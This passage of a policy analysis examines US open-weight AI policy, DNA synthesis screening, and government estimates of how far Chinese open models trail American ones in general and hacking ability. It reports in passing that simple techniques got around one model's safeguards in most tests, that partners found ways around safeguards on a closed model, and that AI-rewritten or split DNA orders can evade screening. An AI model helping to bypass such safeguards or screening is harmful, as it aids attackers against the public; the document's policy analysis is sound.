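The chapter that contains these measures opens by urging the government to prevent adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". A Chinese laboratory that downloads an American model and saves the cost of training its own is free-riding in this sense, as NTIA had pointed out. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open models unexpected because some members of the administration were concerned that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

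The White House did not resolve the conflict. It could have argued that Chinese developers had little need of American weights after R1, so publishing them would help other countries more than it helped China, but this would stop being true if the plan succeeded. Chinese laboratories would have more to gain from downloading American open models once those models led again.

The plan does not discuss restricting weights in any of its recommendations, or estimate how long a restriction would delay anyone. The White House came closest to such an estimate in the chapter on testing. It wrote that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in the most advanced American models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". This resembles NTIA's idea of treating closed models as a leading indicator for open ones. It implies that adversaries' models lag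 behind American ones, but the White House did not say by how long.

In another chapter, the White House told the government to "appropriately balance the dissemination of cutting-edge AI technologies with national security concerns". The only action under that heading is to help AI companies protect themselves against hackers, disloyal employees and similar threats, and it does not address when to withhold weights.

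### Controlling DNA orders instead of weights

The White House warned that AI could create new ways for malicious people to make harmful pathogens, and it recommended measures that would work mainly outside the model.

Laboratories usually order DNA from companies that make it to specification. To screen an order, a supplier compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. The White House wanted every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that do both, and the government to enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. It also asked its science office to help suppliers share information about suspicious customers, so that someone turned away by one company could not go to another. CAISI and the security agencies would test advanced models for their ability to help with biological and other weapons.

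Together with the passage on open models, this amounts to a strategy of letting information spread while guarding materials. The White House never described it that way, and the two passages do not refer to each other. The strategy has an advantage over restricting weights, because screening orders works equally well whether the buyer got advice from a Chinese model or an American one. It also works against people who jailbreak a closed model.

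A supplier can refuse to fill a DNA order, but a cyberattack involves no equivalent order, so the White House relied on preparation instead. It proposed a center where operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure could share warnings, and it encouraged them to use AI for defense.

### What has happened to screening

The screening requirement was overdue by the end of summer 2025. The Biden administration's 2024 framework covered federally funded researchers but relied on suppliers to attest that they complied. In May 2025, Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still could not determine in July 2026 whether the office had done so, and the Wilson Center found no replacement in August.

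The new policy came on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from approved suppliers. Each supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of a DNA sequence) through screening software that NIST has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. These details come from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

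An institution that violates the policy can also lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, even if only one researcher broke the rules. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, NIST sets the standards and verifies the screening software, while the health department keeps a public list of approved suppliers.

This formally fulfills the plan's first biosecurity recommendation, but the policy will not take full effect until October 2027, more than two years after the White House published the plan. Developers have been free to release stronger open models in the meantime. Restricting American weights could have kept such models unavailable for that whole period only if foreign developers had needed more than two years to catch up.

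The policy also does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, and terrorists are unlikely to have federal grants. It will therefore protect the public mainly if suppliers decide to screen all their customers. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers might find that simpler, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that those selling only to private buyers have little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, adds that American requirements could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers.

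Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but found other weaknesses, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worried that someone could spread orders for short fragments across several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for DNA-making machines apply only to new ones, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it.

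Esvelt's concern is one reason the plan's second recommendation, on sharing customer data, matters. Suppliers who compare records might notice a divided order that may look ordinary to any one of them. The Wilson Center found no sign of a sharing mechanism in August 2026. The November policy partly fills this gap, since screeners will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, who could connect them. That will not help with fragments too short for anyone to screen.

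AI could also weaken screening. A model that designs proteins can rewrite a dangerous one so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but the protein may still work. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports tests of four screening programs on AI-rewritten sequences cut into pieces. Two programs, which their makers had recently updated against this kind of evasion, reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides. The other two improved after further upgrades. These results are encouraging for the new policy's threshold, although its effectiveness depends on suppliers installing the updates and screening developers keeping pace with design tools.

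Some committed supporters of DNA screening have become more cautious about it. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) work for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity nonprofit that has made screening a priority. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they write that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because new methods can assemble genomes from short pieces. They also think AI agents may defeat many current screening procedures unless companies patch them, and they accept that screening might one day become less robust than they had hoped. If that happened, preventing misuse would depend more on the models themselves.

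The plan's third measure, testing models, moved fastest. By August 2026, CAISI had published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It had also published a preliminary assessment, with its British counterpart, of the hacking abilities of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3. But the Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies use the results, and the plan doesn't say what the government should do if a test shows that an open model is dangerous.

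### Same freedom to publish, different reasons

The government's practical advice on releasing model weights barely changed between the two administrations. In July 2024, NTIA's position was that American companies could publish their weights, since it had too little evidence of added risk to justify a restriction. The White House took the same position in July 2025 because it wanted American models to spread.

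In NTIA's terms, the White House chose promoting openness over monitoring and preparing to act. It kept part of the monitoring, since CAISI would still test models, but dropped the step of deciding beforehand which findings would lead to a restriction.

NTIA based its advice on a comparison of risks and benefits, so a convincing study of biological uplift could have changed it. BIS attached a similar condition in January 2025, when it exempted open weights from its export rule only "for now". The White House, by contrast, stated no condition under which it would stop supporting open models. Evidence that a model was dangerous would not weaken the White House's claim that open models can become global standards, because a dangerous model could also become a standard.

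Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, welcomed the change. In Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*, he wrote that the NTIA report was far more positive about open models than earlier policy under Biden, but much less able to set the agenda. That assessment of its authority is fair, since NTIA could advise a president, while the plan set out the president's own policy for the whole government.

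The plan's support for open models may still have an unwritten limit. In June 2026, after Anthropic's partners reported ways to get around the safeguards on one of its most advanced closed models, the administration used a temporary export control to limit access by non-Americans. Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities had veered from the plan and left the market uncertain. The episode showed that officials would restrict a model they considered dangerous, despite what they had written about leaving developers alone. They could do so because Anthropic still controlled access to the model. A government that wants to restrict an open model this way has to decide before its release.

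### Supporters and critics

The broadest statement of support came a year after the plan, when more than 200 companies and organizations, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24. They argued that open weights let organizations use cheap, specialized models for routine work, pay for the most advanced ones only when needed, and avoid being locked into one supplier. The signatories asked for much the same help as the White House had proposed, such as more computing power for start-ups and researchers, which suggests that the plan had not yet met the demand.

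The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answered mainly that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers', and that many teams can find and fix more flaws than a few companies can. They also warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since someone could break into or misuse them without outsiders noticing.

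Open models help defenders more in software than in biology, which the letter does not mention. A company that uses an open model to find a flaw in its software can often fix it in days, but a public health agency that learns of a new pathogen needs vaccines, tests and hospital beds, which the model cannot supply as quickly.

The signatories opposed "premature" restrictions and wanted protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms". They did not say when a restriction would stop being premature. A government that waited for a demonstrated harm could also learn about the danger too late, a problem NTIA had conceded. Many signatories have a commercial interest, because they sell chips, cloud services or products that customers use with open models.

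Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly described open models as inherently unsafe, according to the Wilson Center, and Nvidia and other American companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in response. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. Amodei's objection and the White House's argument do not directly contradict each other, because a model can be unsafe to publish even if withholding it would help a Chinese competitor gain users. The plan leaves the company that built the model to judge which loss is larger.

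### American open models since the plan

OpenAI published gpt-oss, the open-weight model it had tested for biological risk, on August 5, 2025, thirteen days after the White House released the plan. The plan had little to do with the release, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced an open-weight model in March. DeepSeek's success was probably a bigger influence on OpenAI's decision.

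Other American releases followed. In November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, published Olmo 3 along with its training data, which the White House had said academic research often needs. Nvidia began releasing its Nemotron 3 models in December. It has a particular reason to give models away, because it sells chips for running them.

As of late 2026, Chinese developers still publish the most capable open-weight models. They also gained users after the plan appeared, and six months later, in January 2026, downloads of Qwen models on Hugging Face passed 700 million.

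The plan lets developers decide whether to release their models openly. OpenAI and Google both signed the letter in favor of open weights, and both publish some models, but they keep their best ones closed because they earn money by selling access. A Chinese company with fewer foreign customers gives up less revenue when it publishes its best model, and it gains attention it could not easily buy. The White House wanted the United States to have the leading open models, but it gave the companies that could build them no reason to give up that income.

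While American open models trail Chinese ones, restricting their release would do little to delay the spread of general abilities, because people can already download a better Chinese model. A restriction would buy more time if it stopped a company such as OpenAI from publishing its best model, but the plan would let the company decide whether to publish.

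## Government measurements of how far Chinese open models lag

The time the government could gain by keeping the best American models closed depends on how far behind Chinese developers are. NTIA had wanted officials to track a similar interval, the policymaking runway. The 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI estimated in May 2026 that the best Chinese model was about eight months behind, and its July results imply about six. Other testers' estimates range from two to ten months, sometimes for the same model.

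### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI published its first evaluation on September 30, 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI did not express the gap in months.

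Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, and CAISI published its evaluation on December 12. CAISI called the model the most capable yet from China, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on a set of high school competition math problems, 93.1% to 91.8%, but solved only 40.0% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%.

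CAISI's table of scores also includes gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025, so readers can roughly estimate how much time the government would have bought by stopping that release.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 42.6% | 44.6% | 54.8% | 56.2% |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 42.2% | 36.0% | 36.7% | 50.5% |
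| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 49.5% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

In software engineering, withholding gpt-oss would not have delayed rivals, because DeepSeek R1-0528 was already online and did about as well. On CVE-Bench, Kimi K2 Thinking overtook gpt-oss in November, so the delay would have been about three months. On Cybench, none of these Chinese models matched gpt-oss, so the delay would have been longer than three months. These estimates assume that no Chinese model missing from the table caught up sooner. Differences of a few points may be due to chance.

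### From test scores to months

CAISI (2026) first reported a lag in months in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026. It used item response theory, a method from psychological testing that uses a single set of exam results to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

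p = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results. For the May estimate it used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

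CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) On that scale, the formula becomes:

p = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(difficulty − ability) / 400</sup>)

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are 10<sup>460/400</sup>, or about 14, times as high. If DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance on a task, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 14 to 1, which is a chance of 93%. The same calculation works for easier and harder tasks:

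| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 5% | 43% |
| 20% | 78% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The difference is small on easy tasks and large on tasks that DeepSeek's model solves only occasionally. The odds implied by overall benchmark scores differ by less than a factor of 14, because most benchmarks include some tasks that both models solve and some that neither solves.

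To convert the gap from points to months, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date. It then fits one straight line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones, counting a model as leading if it scored higher than every earlier model from its country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 800 was about what American models had reached eight months earlier, when OpenAI released GPT-5.

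American models gained about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 28 points, or about half a month of progress at that rate. The choice of tests can shift the result much more. The formula also gives each model a single ability score, so a model strong in mathematics and weak at hacking gets an average that describes neither well.

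### GLM-5.2 and a six-month delay

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The lag was therefore about six months overall and four months in hacking.

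These figures are not strictly comparable with the eight-month lag that CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. CAISI had since dropped abstract reasoning from its tests, an area where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. GLM-5.2 did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language. Part of the apparent two-month gain may come from the change in tests.

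The overall result can be used to estimate how much time a restriction would buy. Suppose OpenAI had planned to publish GPT-5.2's weights in December 2025 and the government had stopped it. When Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, anyone could download a model of about the same overall ability, so the restriction would have bought about six months.

This estimate assumes that OpenAI would have published GPT-5.2's weights as soon as the model was ready. If OpenAI had planned to wait until March, the restriction would have gained only three months. The estimate also assumes that no other open-weight model had matched GPT-5.2 before June. CAISI's scores support the second assumption, since they place DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April, only at the level of GPT-5.

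The six-month estimate is for overall ability, so a government worried about hacking would need a separate one. GLM-5.2 matched a newer American model in hacking than it did overall, so some earlier open-weight model may already have been as good at hacking as GPT-5.2. In that case, the restriction would have delayed hackers by less than six months.

Officials deciding whether to restrict an American model's weights would normally have to guess how much a Chinese developer would slow down without them. This example doesn't require that guess, because OpenAI kept GPT-5.2's weights private and the June date already includes any such slowdown. Z.ai could still have learned from GPT-5.2's answers through OpenAI's service, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) believes that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. GLM-5.2 might have come later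 if OpenAI had offered no public access at all.

### Tests of hacking ability

Since July 2026, CAISI's public tests of new Chinese models have focused on hacking. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published their results on July 23, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the company's deadline for publishing the weights. CAISI finished its earlier report on GLM-5.2 three weeks after that model's release, and NIST (2026) published it nine days later.

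UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how far it gets toward turning each into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

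The institutes also tested each model on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies mainly to small, poorly defended systems.

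The institutes gave no lag in months for Kimi K3. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone and warned that the estimate was less certain than those for other models.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer to the American leaders. In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on October 30 that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

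GLM-5.3 also provides a real example of a restriction buying time, although the restricted model was closed. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks without human help, and gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, wrote in September that models with similar abilities had arrived, and that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. By their account, the defenders had about a five-month head start.

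Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its limited release worked, but Z.ai's own figures support the same conclusion. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview in July. The testing conditions may have differed, so the scores show only that the models were probably close. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos 5, which scored 78.0% in Z.ai's comparison.

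Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks after announcing the model, saying it needed to finish security assessments and strengthen safeguards. The Chinese government may have had access to the model then, so lags measured from public releases can overstate how long a restriction would delay the Chinese state.

### Disputes over CAISI's results

Chinese developers' own results imply much shorter lags than CAISI's. DeepSeek's scores put V4 Pro about level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were two months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

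Much of the disagreement about DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from the choice of benchmarks. On public tests of science and mathematics, the model was within about six points of GPT-5.5. It scored 44% on PortBench, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5, and was 33 points behind on a set of abstract puzzles that outsiders cannot freely download. DeepSeek's own report included neither test.

Private tests are useful because developers can train a model to do well on public benchmarks, and the questions sometimes end up in the training data by accident. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, whereas a company can leave out of its report the tests on which its model did poorly. But nobody outside the government can rerun PortBench to check for mistakes, and as of May CAISI had not yet published a detailed description of it.

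Two pieces of evidence suggest that CAISI's choice of tests did not create the gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also far behind on CAISI's public collection of hacking challenges, scoring 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from some of the tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, an independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

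Cost comparisons also depend on which American model is chosen. In May, CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro's running costs only with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the one American model that met its criteria for price and ability. DeepSeek's model cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the benchmark. UK AISI compared DeepSeek's model with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an older closed model with similar hacking ability, and estimated that a long simulated attack would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's model and about $85 with Opus 4.5.

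Low costs can partly offset a gap in ability. Suppose a cheap model has a 5% chance of completing an attack. If the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, 14 attempts at $1.19 each would give the attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once, for less than $17 in total.

CAISI also switched off the outer safeguards of the closed American models when it compared their abilities with GLM-5.2's. That is the right way to measure what the models can do, but the public gets the versions with safeguards on. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten attack-development tasks, so it might already have been the most useful model available to a criminal whom the American services would block.

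Some people also doubt CAISI's measurements because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI and so has an incentive to find a long lag. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" (NIST).

The later reports were less one-sided than Lutnick's statement. CAISI acknowledged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and found that GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in hacking. UK AISI, which has no American industry to promote, found GLM-5.2 comparable to the same American model, Opus 4.6, on its own short hacking tasks. CAISI's position therefore probably did not distort its hacking result much.

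### Independent estimates

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI considered the network attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. Through most of 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

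In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave the research group Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3. For general ability, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. Tom's Hardware reported the same figure from Mozilla in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Lags estimated from the company Artificial Analysis's index tend to be shorter. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses the index to calculate a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI had put eight months behind. The widest gap on the index was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

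| Source | Model tested | Abilities | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 2.2 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

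The differences arise partly because the indexes measure different things. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 58% of the Artificial Analysis index came from short programming problems and tasks for AI agents. These skills are commercially useful and easy for developers to train for. Epoch AI's index uses a method similar to CAISI's and accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. Kimi K3 was about one and a half months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but about five months on scaling01's estimate of its Epoch score.

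Analysts can also count the months differently, either by finding the older American model with the closest score or by measuring the distance between two trend lines, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For Kimi K3, using trend lines lengthened the estimated lag from about 1.5 months to 2.9 on one index, and from about 5.3 to 6.1 on the other. Lags also look shortest on the day a Chinese developer releases a new model, and they grow until the next release.

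A different index would change the six-month example. According to yaroslavvb, the first closed model to match DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the Artificial Analysis index was Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, must therefore have scored lower than DeepSeek V4 Pro. By that measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro's release in April would have ended the delay a little over four months after GPT-5.2 came out.

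### Looking forward instead of back

All of these estimates measure the age of the American model that a Chinese model has just matched. An official deciding whether to restrict a new American model needs to know how long Chinese developers will take to match that one. The two figures can be very different when American progress is uneven.

Suppose the best American model scores 110 in April and its successor scores 150 in July. A Chinese model reaches 110 in August, so the backward lag is four months. If Chinese models gain five points a month, they will need another eight months to reach 150, matching the July model the following April, nine months after its release. An official who relied on the four-month figure would underestimate the time bought by more than half.

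scaling01 made this kind of forecast for general ability in July 2026. Kimi K3 was then about five months behind on the Epoch index, but the Chinese trend line would not reach Mythos Preview's estimated score until March 2027, eleven months after its release. Trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone gave a date in December 2026. UK AISI warned the same month that its own figure of 4 to 7 months did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

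Chinese developers quickly matched US advances in hacking. GLM-5.3 arrived by September. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's latest model matched Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new simulated networks. Moonshot released the model in October and its weights in November, about five months after Anthropic's release. UK AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. For hacking, at least, the backward lag has recently been a fair guide to how long a lead lasts.

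### The missing measurement for biology

CAISI has not published a comparable figure for biology. Its report on GLM-5.2 includes a biological test, but the test measured how well the model's safeguards worked. CAISI put sensitive questions to several models and recorded how often they answered and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones.

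According to CAISI, the test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". A model that gave long, confident and wrong laboratory instructions would score higher than one that gave a short, correct answer. Accuracy matters because bad advice from models was one reason novices failed in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

The general science benchmarks mix biology with physics and chemistry, and CAISI reported no separate biology scores, so they do not show how far Chinese models lag in biology. On one benchmark, a set of science olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0%, each with a standard error of about three points. These scores on exam questions do not show whether either model could find the mistake in a failed experiment. The assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 covered only hacking.

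No other US agency appears to have published an estimate of how far Chinese models lag in biology either. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, noted that DeepSeek R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test on which people averaged 22.6%, according to a Chinese translation of its report (Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026)). That score is a reason for concern, but it does not show when an American model reached the same level. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss directly compared American and Chinese models on biology, but it dates from August 2025 and did not give the lag in months.

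A model's lag in other abilities is a poor guide to its lag in hacking. GLM-5.2's overall lag was two months longer than its lag in hacking, and Kimi K2 Thinking matched GPT-5 in competition mathematics but was far behind it on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. UK AISI cautioned that its hacking results do not show how models perform in other areas.

CAISI could measure the lag by giving current Chinese models the tests that led OpenAI to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology in July 2025. If no Chinese open-weight model has reached that level, the lag is already more than sixteen months, and withholding an American open-weight model with that ability would still buy time. If one reached it last spring, withholding the American model would no longer buy any time.

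The government may already know from classified tests how far Chinese open models lag. It has reason to keep the details secret, because a terrorist could use a ranking of open-weight models by biological ability to choose which one to download. It could avoid most of that risk by publishing the lag in months without naming the model.

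## The 2026 federal review of new models and its exemption for open weights

In June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The review that followed is voluntary, concentrates on hacking and, according to several news outlets, leaves out open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreigners use two of its closed models without a license, although Anthropic could still withdraw those models.

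### What the June order asks for

Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) reports that Trump called off the signing of an earlier version on May 21 because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning the American lead in AI. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

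The order responded to fears about hacking. The law firm WilmerHale told clients in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the latest American models could reportedly find and exploit software flaws faster than anything before them. Defenders who get such a model first can repair their systems, but attackers can use it to do great damage.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities". The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose and who might include operators of critical infrastructure.

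The 30 days are those before the release to partners, not the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on September 1 and to everyone else on October 1, the government can start testing on August 2. That gives the government 60 days with the model before the public release, and the banks and power companies 30. Developers of closed models can easily release them in stages like this. A company that plans to publish its weights would have to add a private stage first and trust every partner not to leak them.

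The order also directed agencies to use the time to strengthen their own systems, starting within 30 days. By the same deadline, they were to form a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

The government cannot use the order to block a release. Both the May draft and the signed version rule out mandatory licensing, although Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* noted that some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". The clause ruling out licensing covers the "publication" of new models as well as their development and distribution, so agencies could not cite the order to require a license for posting weights.

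### No test for biological risk

The order covers models based on their hacking ability and does not mention biology. A model that could guide a novice through making a virus but wrote poor attack code would therefore fall below the threshold. Biden's 2023 order considered both biological and hacking dangers.

CAISI can still test for biological risks under its separate agreements with developers. The August framework may also cover biological risks, since the reported definition of a covered model refers to "national security risks" without explaining them. But people who described the framework to the Wall Street Journal mentioned only cybersecurity and hacking.

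A short review suits software better than biology. Engineers can fix many software flaws in 30 days, whereas the government took fifteen months longer than planned just to write its new policy on DNA screening. Biology would therefore need the earliest warning, but the review does not cover it.

### What companies learned on August 4

Officials previewed the framework for companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI at the White House on August 4, 2026. The administration has not published it, and almost everything known about its contents comes from anonymous sources.

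The exemption is the best supported of these reported details. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would have to volunteer them for testing. Axios' *Scoop* and the Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) each reported the exemption from their own sources, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported it. The White House had not commented on the exemption when Tech Brew covered it that week.

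Some details come only from Axios. Its sources said the framework defines neither "state of the art" nor a national security risk. During the review, a developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who uses it. Officials reportedly asked for models close to their final form.

Axios also reported a clause stating that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models "once they've been released". Restricting a model after its release would achieve little. The clause, as reported, does not address the weeks before release, when the government could still act. But because open models are exempt from the review, officials might not know by then that a model is dangerous.

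### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The Commerce Department had meanwhile taken a much stronger measure. On June 12, it notified Anthropic by letter that any foreign person would need a license to use Mythos 5, the company's most capable model at hacking, or Fable 5, a public version with safeguards. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

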